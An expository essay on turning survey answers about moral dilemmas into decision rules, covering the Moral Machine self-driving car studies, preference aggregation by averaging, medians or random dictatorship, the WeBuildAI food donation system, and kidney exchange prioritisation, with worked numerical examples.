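### Equal treatment still needs a rule

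In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue that what people want should be called "impartiality", not "equality". By impartiality they mean only that certain considerations, here the victims' personal characteristics, do not influence the decision. A car that ignores age and gender therefore still needs some other way to decide whom to hit.

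Suppose a car is heading for a woman and can avoid her only by swerving into a man. Choosing at random is impartial and gives them equal chances of surviving. Always staying on course is also impartial, but the woman is certain to die because of where she was standing. The car could also alternate, staying on course in one accident and swerving in the next.

Some cases need a combination of rules. Suppose a car will kill a mother and her child if it stays on course, only the child if it swerves left, and only the mother if it swerves right. A random choice among the three options would kill both a third of the time. Saving as many lives as possible requires swerving but doesn't determine which way, so the car would have to pick left or right at random.

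Paulo and colleagues tested three rules in dilemmas about age, gender and status. Most participants preferred to be impartial, and the most attractive impartial rule was to stay on course, ahead of choosing at random. In the Moral Machine, where visitors could usually choose based on the victims' characteristics, staying on course had the weakest effect of the nine attributes. A preference that looks negligible in one set of questions can therefore decide the outcome in another.

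### Whether policymakers should use the results

In a letter to *Nature*, *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*, Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) objected to using the results for policy. Awad and colleagues had argued in the original article that policymakers should know what the public expects, because people who reject a car's ethical rules may refuse to use the car. They did not ask policymakers to follow public opinion.

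The article also warned that governments that give children no priority will have to explain why, and will inevitably face a strong backlash when a car sacrifices a child in a dilemma. This prediction relies on the disputed finding. If four in five people want cars to ignore age, a car programmed to sacrifice the elderly could cause a backlash too.

### Comparing countries by other means

The three clusters of countries came from one website and one type of question. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) later compared countries using trolley problems instead. It analysed 70,000 people's answers to the switch, footbridge and loop cases. In the loop case, the side track curves back towards the five workers, and the trolley stops only because it hits the one person on that track.

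On average across countries, 81% approved of sacrificing one person in the switch case, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case. The order was the same in all 42 countries, but approval rates varied. The Moral Machine's larger effects follow the same pattern.

These answers came from another part of the Moral Machine website, so they are not independent confirmation. Of those who completed the website's survey, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. Respondents' approval of pushing the man was high compared with that of philosophers, 22% of whom approved in the PhilPapers results. Awad and colleagues note that younger generations approve of it more, and that other features of the sample may also have contributed.

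In the same study, the United States was among the Western countries most willing to sacrifice one person, while China and Japan were among the least willing in Asia, so comparing only these countries exaggerates the difference between East and West. Willingness was higher in countries with high relational mobility, meaning that people can easily form new relationships. The correlations were between 0.56 and 0.67 and held after controlling for individualism, income and religiosity. One possible explanation is that people who endorse such sacrifices seem less trustworthy, which is a greater disadvantage where friends are hard to replace.

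*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) is a separate study of 27,502 people in 45 countries. Participants rated the acceptability of a sacrifice from 1 to 9. The researchers varied whether the person making the sacrifice had to use physical force on the victim, and whether the victim's death was a means of saving the others or a side effect. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis.

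Using force made the sacrifice less acceptable in the Eastern, Southern and Western groups of countries, by between 0.6 and 1.1 points in the trolley cases. Western participants objected to force more strongly when the death was a means of saving others. Bago and colleagues tested for this combined effect in each group using Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. They required a factor above 10. The factor was about 150 billion for the West, 9.4 for the South and 0.6 for the East, so the results for the South and East were inconclusive.

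Small samples may be the reason. The main analysis excluded 80.6% of participants, mostly because they already knew such dilemmas. That left 323 people in the East for this test, compared with the planned 1,800. With people who knew the dilemmas included, there was strong evidence in the South but not in the East.

The Moral Machine's link between individualism and saving more characters has less support. Bago and colleagues found no evidence that people in collectivistic countries were less accepting of sacrificing one person to save several. Trolley problems differ from the Moral Machine's question because they also require someone to act against the victim, but the link may be specific to the Moral Machine's format or its visitors.

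Awad and colleagues thought the order of approval that countries shared suggested basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms, but *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they had no evidence for this. Cultural norms could also explain the order, since every country in the study might have a norm against pushing people off bridges.

These samples also consist largely of young, educated people with internet access. Results from remote communities are less uniform. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, indigenous people in the Yalimo valley in Papua were less inclined than Canadians to sacrifice one person for several. But *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of such sacrifices among a horticultural population in Nicaragua.

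### Certain deaths and perfect recognition

In the Moral Machine's 13 dilemmas, every death and every character's identity is certain. Visitors could use the designers' icons for injury and for an unknown outcome only when building their own dilemmas. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions are technologically unrealistic but say they needed them to keep the project manageable.

Uncertainty can change which option saves more people. Suppose staying on course exposes two pedestrians to a 20% risk of death each, while swerving exposes one pedestrian to a 50% risk. Staying on course endangers more people but causes 0.4 deaths on average, against 0.5 for swerving. Some people might choose to stay because it causes fewer deaths on average, or because it avoids placing such a high risk on one person. The Moral Machine has no data on either preference, so a model trained on its answers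 cannot learn them.

Misidentifying pedestrians has a similar effect. Suppose one pedestrian in ten is a child, and a car's software recognises 90% of children but mistakes 10% of adults for children. Among 1,000 pedestrians, it will correctly label 90 children and wrongly label 90 adults. A car that gives priority to anyone labelled a child will favour an adult half the time. *The Immoral Machine* (2019) accuses the original researchers of "breathtakingly reckless assumptions", including some about what current self-driving cars can decide.

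Nobody knows how often real drivers face such dilemmas. Awad and colleagues point out that drivers who die cannot report one, and that survivors may not have noticed they were in one. They argue that society has to agree on rules in advance, however rare the cases are. But a car also distributes risk on journeys where nobody crashes, for instance when it chooses how much room to leave a cyclist.

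In a 2017 virtual-reality experiment by Leon Sütfeld and colleagues, participants controlled a car and had to choose which of two obstacles to hit. The obstacles included people, animals and objects. A simple model that gave each obstacle a single value described the choices well, which supports the additive rule used for Moral Machine answers. Severe time pressure made the choices less consistent. The setting was more realistic than the Moral Machine's, but participants still had to hit one of the obstacles. In 2023, Dario Cecchini and colleagues proposed a more thorough change, using virtual-reality scenes of everyday, low-stakes traffic in which participants judge a driver's character and actions as well as the consequences.

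Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, asked nearly 11,000 people in eight countries where in its lane a self-driving car should drive in ordinary traffic. The car's position affected both the probability and the severity of accidents with other road users. Most participants took both into account, and their answers were very similar across countries. This is compatible with the Moral Machine's clusters, because choosing a position in a lane does not require ranking a child against an elderly person.

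## Turning 1.3 million people's answers into one decision rule

Some of the Moral Machine's creators also wanted to use its answers to make decisions. They worked with computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University to build a rule that a self-driving car could apply in a fraction of a second (Noothigattu et al.). The researchers call the respondents voters, and their data consist of 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 people, about 14 each. They intend the rule only for emergencies in which the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law does not determine what it should do.

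### One set of weights per voter

The system describes each outcome with 23 numbers, written x. Twenty of them count the characters of each type, such as girls or male doctors. The other three record whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many there are in total. Each voter has 23 matching weights, β. The voter's score for an outcome, β·x, is the sum of each number multiplied by its weight.

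People do not always choose the outcome with the higher score, so the model includes random variation. Each time a voter compares two outcomes, x and z, the model draws a value for each from a bell curve centred on its score, with a variance of one half. The voter picks the outcome with the higher value. The difference between the two values has a variance of 1, so the probability of choosing x is

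$$P(x \text{ over } z) = \Phi(\beta \cdot (x - z))$$

Here Φ(d) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below d. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.58 when x leads by 0.2, and 0.98 when x leads by 2.

As in the ten-person example, Noothigattu and colleagues gave each voter the weights that made that voter's recorded answers most probable (maximum likelihood). The likelihood has no lower peaks where the search could get stuck, so a computer can fit more than a million voters one after another.

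A car in an emergency has no time to consult 1.3 million models. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore average the weights in advance:

$$\bar{\beta} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \beta_i$$

The car uses these averaged weights to score whatever outcomes are available and picks the highest score.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that many voting rules, when applied to the averaged model, would give the same result as this method. One is the Borda count, in which each voter ranks the options and an option earns a point for every option ranked below it. The proof covers any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for moving up someone's ranking.

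The averaged model also avoids a known defect of the Borda count, which is that removing losing options can change the winner. Suppose half of the voters rank five options in the order x, u, v, y, w and the other half in the order y, w, x, u, v. With one voter from each half, x gets 4 + 2 = 6 points and y gets 1 + 4 = 5, so x wins. If u and v are unavailable, x gets 2 points and y gets 3, so y wins although nobody has changed their mind about x and y. With averaged weights, removing a losing outcome does not change the other scores.

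These results concern the averaged model. They do not guarantee that the separate voters would elect the same outcome.

### A worked example

Suppose there are only three voters and three features: the number of adults, the number of children, and whether the group is crossing legally. The car can spare either one child crossing legally or two adults crossing illegally.

| | Weight per adult | Weight per child | Weight for legal crossing | Score of one child, legal | Score of two adults, illegal |
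|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Second voter | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Third voter | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The second and third voters favour the child, and so do the averaged weights, by 1.2 to 1.0.

If the first voter's weight per adult rises from 0.6 to 1.5, the average weight per adult rises to 0.8, and the adults win by 1.6 to 1.2. The first voter already favoured the adults, so no voter's preference has changed, and two of the three still favour the child.

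The result changes because averaging depends on the size of the weights, and in this model large weights mean consistent choices. The first voter now scores the adults at 3.0 and the child at 1.0, and would choose the adults 98% of the time. The second voter would choose the child only 58% of the time. There is a case for giving more influence to people who feel strongly, but someone can also answer consistently by following a simple rule without much thought, such as always saving the larger group.

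### What the 98.2% measures

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the averaged model on 3,000 dilemmas. For each one, they repeatedly picked a voter at random and drew a ranking of the outcomes from that voter's model. They then used the Borda count to find the winner. The averaged model chose the same winner 98.2% of the time when there were two outcomes and 95.1% when there were ten.

Both sides of this comparison come from the same fitted models, so the figures show only that little is lost by merging the voters' models into one. They don't measure how well the models describe the voters or whether the decisions are right. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test the fitting on the real data, because nobody knows which outcome the 1.3 million people would elect.

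The altered example would even count as a success in this test. The three voters' models choose the child 2%, 58% and 73% of the time, an average of 44%, so the adults also win the simulated vote, matching the averaged model's choice. The child would have won a simple count of which outcome each voter prefers, two to one.

In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a small neural network on Moral Machine answers. It correctly predicted 77% of people's choices in dilemmas that were not in its training data. The network makes the same prediction for everyone who faces a given dilemma, so even when it predicts the majority's choice, it is wrong about everyone who chose differently.

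### Fourteen answers and 23 weights

One person's 14 answers are too few to determine their 23 weights. Each answer shows only that one combination of weights is probably greater than another. If none of the person's dilemmas included a doctor, their answers give no direct evidence of the weight they give to doctors.

If a voter's 14 comparisons all differ in independent ways, infinitely many sets of weights will fit the answers perfectly, whatever the answers were. Doubling any of these sets of weights makes the recorded answers more probable, so maximum likelihood has no finite solution. The size of the fitted weights then depends on when the computation stops or what limits the programmer sets. As the example showed, voters with larger weights have more influence on the average.

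More answers would not determine a unique value for each of the 23 weights either, because the total number of characters is the sum of the 20 character counts. Adding 0.1 to the weight for the total and subtracting 0.1 from the weight for each of the 20 counts changes none of the predictions.

Noothigattu and colleagues accept that 14 comparisons may be too few to model individuals accurately. They ran simulations with 20 artificial voters whose true weights they knew. With 10 features and 30 comparisons per voter, the fitted models picked the right winner from five options 84.3% of the time. With 20 features, accuracy fell to 74.6%, and reaching 88.2% took 100 comparisons per voter. The artificial voters followed the additive rule exactly, so real people would probably be harder to model.

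One remedy is to let voters' answers inform each other's models. Kim and colleagues assume that the weights of people in the same group, such as a country, are scattered around a group average:

$$w_i \sim \text{Normal}(w^g, \Sigma^g)$$

Here w_i is one person's list of weights and w^g is the group's average. Σ^g describes how much people differ on each weight and which weights tend to vary together. If people who value babies highly also tend to value pregnant women highly, the model can use someone's answers about babies to estimate their weight for pregnant women. Kim and colleagues estimated the group's average weights and each person's weights from 1,287 answers by 99 Danes.

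For a single weight, the calculation is a compromise between the person's answers and the group's average:

$$\text{pooled weight} = \text{group average} + \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2} \times (\text{own estimate} - \text{group average})$$

Here s is the typical difference between people and e is the typical error in an estimate from one person's answers alone. Suppose the group's average weight per adult is 0.5, s is 0.2 and e is 0.6. The fraction is then 0.1, and the first voter's extreme weight of 1.5 shrinks to 0.6, the voter's original weight, so the child wins again. If the voter answers many more questions and e falls to 0.1, the fraction rises to 0.8 and the pooled weight to 1.3.

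Pooling improves predictions on average, but it can misrepresent people with unusual views. After 14 answers, someone who really gives each adult a weight of 1.5 looks much the same as someone who clicked carelessly, and the model pulls both towards the group's average.

### Voters who know the subject

Another remedy is to ask fewer people more questions. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, did this with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that takes surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Its dispatchers decided where each donation went. They often chose what was convenient, and 20% of the recipients got 70% of the donations. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers time but tends to favour wealthier areas, where many of the donors are.

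The researchers built models of 23 participants: three employees, six donors, eight recipient organisations and six volunteers. They chose features such as travel time, the local poverty rate and the time since an organisation's last donation, drawing on earlier interviews with people involved in the service. They left out the type of organisation and its address, which might have revealed the race, gender or age of its clients and led to biased answers.

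Lee and colleagues asked each participant 40 to 50 questions about which of two recipients should get a donation, and had them explain their thinking aloud. Those who continued also wrote their own scoring rules, and 13 then answered another 50 to 100 questions. The researchers used 50 new comparisons to test both the handwritten rules and the models learned from participants' answers. Among the 14 participants for whom they reported results, the learned models predicted 83% of choices on average, and the handwritten rules 78%. The learned models' accuracy ranged from 56% to 94%. Noothigattu and colleagues did not run such a test on individual voters in the Moral Machine data.

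Fifteen participants chose whether a model learned from their answers or one based on rules they wrote should represent them, and ten picked the learned model. The director of a shelter and food pantry preferred his rules, although they predicted only 76% of his answers, compared with 90% for the learned model. He thought a policy should come from principles and did not trust his case-by-case answers. An employee of 412 Food Rescue found that she focused on travel time when comparing recipients but on poverty and income when writing rules. Accuracy alone therefore isn't enough to decide which model represents a person best, because people may not want a system to copy their habits.

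For every donation, each participant's model ranks all the available recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. Nearly all participants thought some groups should have more votes than others. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to the nonprofit's employees, 24% to recipients, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. With three employees and eight recipients, each employee had about five times as many votes as each recipient. The system shows the top twelve recipients, with explanations, to a dispatcher, who makes the final decision.

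Lee and colleagues ran the system on 1,760 past donations and compared its first choices with what the dispatchers had done.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Voting system |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index, 0 to 100) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients with the fewest | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
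| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The system spread donations more evenly than the dispatchers had and sent more of them to poor areas, without increasing the distance. This is a good result, but the dispatchers worked partly from memory, so they were not hard to improve on. Choosing recipients at random spread donations more evenly still, with a Gini index of 32, but did not favour poor areas. The comparison also does not show whether combining 23 models worked better than one sensible model would have.

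Informed voters can still be unrepresentative. Everyone who took part was white except one Asian participant. The people who eat the food did not take part, partly because the nonprofit had no contact details for them and partly because they rarely know how the service works. Staff at the recipient organisations represented their interests instead.

### What averaging does to a minority

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines how averaging treats a minority whose members all disagree with the majority in the same way. In its simplified model, members of each group share the same weights, and neither group's weights are larger overall.

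If we draw each group's weights as an arrow, the angle between two arrows measures how much the groups disagree. Suppose the majority cares only about the number of lives and the minority only about whether people are crossing legally. Their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their arrows are at right angles. If every kind of difference between two outcomes is equally likely, the groups disagree about half of all dilemmas, and they would disagree about all of them if the angle were 180 degrees.

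If the minority is 30% of the population, the averaged weights are (0.7, 0.3). This arrow is about 23 degrees from the majority's and 67 degrees from the minority's. The minority gets its way in the following share of disputed cases:

$$\frac{\text{angle between average and majority}}{\text{angle between minority and majority}} = \frac{23.2}{90} \approx 26\%$$

The same calculation for other angles shows that a 30% minority does worse the more it disagrees:

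| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputed cases the minority wins | All cases decided as the minority wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 30% | 88% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% | 63% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% | 27% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% | 0% |

When the groups nearly agree, the minority wins almost its full share of the disputes. When their weights point 150 degrees apart, it wins less than half of that share, because the majority's weights cancel most of its own. A group therefore has less influence the more its moral views differ from the majority's, which is also when it has more to lose.

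These percentages are not estimates for the Moral Machine, because real populations do not divide into two uniform groups and real dilemmas do not vary equally in every direction. If the two groups voted on each dilemma instead of having their preferences averaged, the majority would win every dispute. Averaging lets the minority win some disputes, though fewer than its proportional share.

### Exaggeration, medians and drawing lots

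The minority can lose even this influence if people misreport their preferences. In the 90-degree example, the majority does not care about legal crossing. But suppose it claims to prefer sparing people who cross illegally, and reports weights of about (0.90, −0.43). The average is then

$$0.7 \times (0.90, -0.43) + 0.3 \times (0, 1) \approx (0.63, 0)$$

The false weight exactly cancels the minority's concern for legal crossing, and the majority wins every dispute. Feffer and colleagues prove that a majority can always do this, whatever the minority reports. The majority therefore wins every dispute in any stable outcome, meaning one in which neither group could gain by changing its report. For a 30% minority, a stable outcome exists if and only if the angle between the groups is less than about 155 degrees.

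According to Feffer and colleagues, members of a group can vote strategically without coordinating, as long as they know how large the groups are and where the average points. Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to work this out. The risk is greater in a small system with real stakes. The manager of a large food pantry, for example, might exaggerate how much the number of clients should matter. 412 Food Rescue used the Borda count instead of averaging, but Feffer and colleagues note that this does not necessarily prevent strategic voting.

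They consider two alternatives. The first replaces the average of each weight with its median, the middle value when the voters' weights are put in order. In the three-voter example, the medians are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, whether the first voter's weight per adult is 0.6 or 1.5. The child wins by 1.3 to 1.0 either way, so the first voter gains nothing by exaggerating. But if there are two groups and everyone within a group has the same weights, the median is always the majority's weight, so the minority never wins a dispute.

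The second alternative is random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences.

| Method | Disputed cases won by a 30% minority at 90°, if everyone is honest | Result for the three voters after the first voter's weight rises to 1.5 | Can misreporting help in the two-group model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging the weights | 26% | Two adults | Yes |
| Median of each weight | 0% | Child | No |
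| Random dictatorship | 30% | Child, with a probability of two thirds | No |

Random dictatorship gives the minority a proportional share of influence, and nobody gains by lying, because if they were picked, the car would follow the lie instead of their real preference. But it ignores everyone except the person picked. Two identical accidents could end differently because the car picked different people, and one of those people might hold views that almost everybody finds abhorrent. Economists have called such schemes "unattractive" because they leave too much to chance.

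No method in the table meets all three goals of protecting minorities, resisting manipulation and giving similar decisions in similar cases. Choosing a method is itself a moral decision, and the Moral Machine's visitors had no say in it.

### Whether the result has moral authority

Noothigattu and colleagues argue that society needs some way to decide, because even ethicists cannot agree on the true principles. They borrow an idea from research on fairness in machine learning, that a system without such principles must use an "approximation as agreed upon by society". They suggest that as people agree on ethical or legal principles, programmers could add them to the system, which would then rely on the vote only where the principles don't settle the question.

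They concede that visitors to the website may have been poorly informed or hasty, but believe that combining their answers cancels out much of this noise. But combining answers does not remove errors that voters share. Suppose a common prejudice gives a homeless person a weight of −0.3, and each voter's fitted weight also contains a random error of about 1. Averaging over 1.3 million voters shrinks the random error to about 0.001 but leaves the weight of −0.3 unchanged.

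Choosing the highest score can then strengthen the effect of the prejudice. Visitors favoured the higher-status characters in about two thirds of the dilemmas about status, but a car whose averaged weights reflected that preference would spare an executive over a homeless person every time the two cases were otherwise alike. The network built by Goel and colleagues learned such rankings. Including a pregnant woman in a group made the network about 12 percentage points more likely to favour that group, while including a homeless person made it 4 points less likely and an elderly woman 6 points less likely.

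Noothigattu and colleagues ask whether gender and profession should help determine who lives. A designer could remove those features, and evidence from people who were given the option of equal treatment suggests that most would approve. But the designer would then be overruling the vote on principle. If we can trust some principles enough to overrule 1.3 million people, the lack of a complete moral theory is a weaker reason to rely on votes than it first seems.

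Hubert Etienne, a philosopher who works on AI ethics, objects to the whole approach. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, he argues that the Moral Machine began as a description of people's beliefs and was not sound enough to support automated decisions. In the abstract of his talk *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, he also calls theories of computational social choice, the field that studies how algorithms can combine preferences, a great danger for democracies. The self-selected visitors and forced choices support his objection to the data. But a better survey could fix those problems, so they don't show that combining people's preferences is wrong in principle.

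The philosopher John Harris makes an objection in *The Immoral Machine* that would apply even to a perfect survey. He attributes four steps of reasoning to the project. Researchers find out what the public prefers, use this to claim that the public accepts the car's decisions, treat that acceptance as moral permission, and conclude that manufacturers may program cars to kill some people to save others. Harris rejects all four steps. The third matters most here, because a majority's agreement does not by itself make it permissible to kill someone who never agreed.

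A defender of voting could reply that democratic decisions can be legitimate without being morally correct. People often accept that a government may enforce a law they consider mistaken. But elections have features that the Moral Machine lacked. Voters know that they are voting, the result will bind most of them, and courts can protect individuals from the majority. The website's visitors were answering hypothetical questions, and many lived in countries where a given car would never drive.

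People may refuse to use a car whose ethics they reject, and *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out* adds that even the best moral program would then do no good. That is the practical argument for consulting the public, but it does not supply this authority either, because pedestrians cannot opt out of sharing the road with the car.

The food donation system has a better claim to legitimacy than the Moral Machine rule. Its participants knew what they were deciding, could inspect and reject the models that represented them, and helped decide how many votes each group got. All of them said that including several groups made the system seem fairer. One volunteer trusted the nonprofit less after seeing that its employees gave little weight to poverty and access to food, but she still thought the system was fair because people had built it together. None of the people who eat the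 food took part, so the participants' approval doesn't show whether recipients would approve too.

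## Kidney allocation: learning whom to put first from survey answers

Algorithms already help decide who gets a kidney, whereas self-driving cars may never face the Moral Machine's dilemmas. Some patients have a friend or relative who is willing to donate a kidney but is medically incompatible with them. A kidney exchange lets two such pairs swap, so that each donor gives to the other pair's patient. Longer swaps can involve three or four pairs. All the operations in a swap happen at the same time, so no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. Exchanges in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands use algorithms to find the best set of transplants, but several sets may be equally large. If one pair could swap with either of two others, the patient in one of those two pairs must keep waiting, and which one may depend on incidental details of the software.

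### From 28 comparisons to eight weights

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues proposed using the public's moral judgements to break such ties. In most exchanges a committee sets the priorities, often by an opaque process. The researchers first asked 100 online workers to name four attributes that ought to affect who gets a kidney and four that ought not to. Age came up 80 times as something that should count and 10 times as something that should not. The figures were 53 and 5 for health that depends on behaviour, such as diet and drug use, 44 and 9 for other health problems, and 18 and 5 for dependants. The researchers kept the top three. Their instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably led more people to name it.

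Another 289 workers then compared fictional patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problems. These traits make eight types of patient and 28 possible pairs. Every worker judged all 28 pairs and had to pick one patient from each.

Freedman and colleagues turned the 8,092 answers into weights with the Bradley–Terry model, which treats each comparison as a match between two players. The probability that a respondent chooses patient i over patient j is

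$$P = \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j}$$

This is the rule from the ten-person example in another form, because each weight w is e raised to the patient's value. Only the ratios between weights matter, so the researchers set the highest weight to 1.

| Age | Drinking | Other health | Comparisons won | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | Healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Frequent | Healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
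| 70 | Rare | Healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Frequent | Cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Frequent | Healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Frequent | Cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

The exchange algorithm then runs twice. The first run ignores the weights and finds the largest possible number of transplants. The second run considers only sets with that many transplants and picks the one with the highest total patient weight. The weights therefore cannot reduce the number of transplants in that round.

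The researchers simulated five years of daily matching 20 times. The algorithm matched about 62% of pairs with or without the weights, but with them it matched the most favoured type of patient nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of this difference occurred among pairs that are hard to match, either because the patient has type O blood and can receive only from type O donors, or because the donor has type AB blood and can give only to AB patients.

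### What nine to one measures

Suppose that 90% of answers favour a younger patient over an older one. The formula then gives

$$\frac{w_{\text{young}}}{w_{\text{old}}} = \frac{0.9}{0.1} = 9$$

This ratio measures how widely respondents agree, which may differ from how much more they value the younger patient's transplant. If one patient would gain 20 years of life and an otherwise identical patient 19, perhaps 99% of people would choose the first. The weights would then be 99 to 1 for a difference in benefit of about 5%. Conversely, if half of the respondents think a transplant for a parent is worth ten times as much as one for a childless patient, and the other half think it is worth slightly less, the answers split evenly and the two weights are equal.

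An exchange that maximised total weight would save one patient with a weight of 9 over eight patients with a weight of 1 each. Survey respondents never endorsed such a trade, because every question compared only two patients. For this reason, Freedman and colleagues use the weights only to break ties. They also acknowledge that their top weight being more than four times the second does not mean that saving the first patient is four times as important as saving the second.

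Even when two options save the same number of patients, the size of the weights can change which one is chosen. Suppose an exchange can save either the highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked patients in the table, or two patients of the second-ranked type. The weights favour the first option by 1.003 to 0.472. Freedman and colleagues also tried evenly spaced weights, which keep the same order but run only from 1 down to 0.993. These favour the second option by 1.998 to 1.993. In the simulations, however, switching between the two sets of weights barely changed how often each type of patient was matched. This dependence on the size of the weights does little harm in this system, but it would matter a great deal in one that weighed one patient against several.

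A fixed set of weights also removes disagreement. Some respondents preferred the healthy young heavy drinker to the healthy young patient who rarely drank, but the algorithm always breaks a tie in favour of the patient who rarely drank. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) instead estimates how weights vary across the population. Whenever a pair joins the exchange, the revised algorithm draws a set of weights at random from this distribution and uses it to rank the patients who could receive that pair's kidney. In simulations, the number of matches did not fall, and recipients stood higher in the rankings drawn for their donors, as expected, since the revised algorithm is designed to satisfy those rankings. Like random dictatorship, the method gives minority views some influence by treating similar patients differently.

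### Indecision

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups of about 60 online workers 15 kidney questions. One group had to choose a patient, while the other could also choose to flip a coin. The table shows how often each group chose the patient who got more votes, along with two simple ways of dealing with the coin flips.

| | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Coin |
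|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 83% | 17% | – |
| Coin allowed | 62% | 8% | 30% |
| Coin allowed, leaving out the flips | 89% | 11% | – |
| Coin allowed, splitting the flips equally | 77% | 23% | – |

Neither method reproduces the forced choices. If the people who wanted a coin flip had no leaning, splitting their votes equally would give the more popular patient about 83%. The forced-choice figure is higher, which implies that roughly 70% of them would have picked that patient if forced to choose, assuming the two groups were otherwise alike. These people had a leaning but did not want it to decide who got the kidney.

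When people had to choose between two patients, the vote on one question was 54 to 6. When they could flip a coin instead, 35 chose the coin and the rest split 22 to 5. McElfresh and colleagues describe a similar pattern for two patients who differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. Most people pick the lighter drinker if they must choose, but most would rather flip a coin if they can. A model trained on the forced choices would learn to penalise the fourth drink, which is another case of measurement bias.

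What a machine should do with a vote for the coin depends on the reason for it. People might find the patients too similar, think both deserve the kidney, or want someone else to take responsibility. McElfresh and colleagues turned several such reasons into models and fitted them to another survey, in which each person answered 40 questions. In the model for similar patients, the probability of choosing the coin is

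$$P(\text{coin}) = \frac{e^{\lambda}}{e^{\lambda} + e^{d} + e^{-d}}$$

Here d is the difference between the patients' values and λ is the person's inclination to flip a coin. When λ is 1, the person flips 58% of the time if the patients' values are equal and 27% of the time if they differ by 2. In another model, a flip is more likely when both patients have high values.

Of the 106 people who used the coin at least once, the model for similar patients fitted 29 best and the model for two deserving patients fitted 22 best. A small neural network fitted another 30 best, but it doesn't explain why they were undecided. Each model had only 20 answers per person to fit, so the results are weak evidence about any individual, but they count against the common assumption that indecision always means the options are about equal.

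### Changing answers and changing minds

Most moral surveys ask each question once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues repeated the same kidney questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. To make the repetition harder to notice, they varied the layout and mixed in new questions. In one closely contested pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, supported one elderly dependant, had waited five years and was underweight. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependants, had waited three years and was obese. The first would also be able to work fewer hours after the transplant than the second. Overall, 53% of answers favoured the first patient.

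In the larger of two studies, with 52 people, participants departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time on contested pairs and at most 1% of the time on clear ones. Only five people answered every repeated question the same way each time. Carelessness does not seem to be the cause. On the pair just described, people took an average of 13.7 seconds to depart from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds to give it. Answers also changed more often when a person's fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores.

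Random changes of this kind pull the result of even a large survey towards an even split. If 70% of people lean towards one patient and everyone goes against their own leaning 13% of the time, the survey will record about 65%, and the ratio of the weights will fall from 2.3 to 1.8. A learned weight therefore depends on both how many people hold a view and how consistently they hold it.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed 80% of the time on average, while models of different people agreed 73% of the time. Some disagreement is inevitable with so few answers per session, and even models of an artificial respondent who always followed the same rule agreed only 89% of the time.

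Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about how they made such choices. Half used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum cannot represent. When considering dependants, one person asked only whether a patient had any, because they did not want to weigh one bereaved child's suffering against that of two. A model with a fixed weight per dependant has to count the second child as much as the first. Other interviewees counted dependants only if they were young, or considered waiting time only once it approached five years, the point at which they had heard that dialysis patients face a greater risk of death.

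In hard cases, some people gave each patient points, while others set aside small differences until a single attribute decided the choice. Four of the 20 changed their opinions during the interview. One first said that working hours should not matter, then began using them as a sign of quality of life. A survey that records only the final choice would miss this reasoning, and it might record a different choice if it gave people no time to reason.

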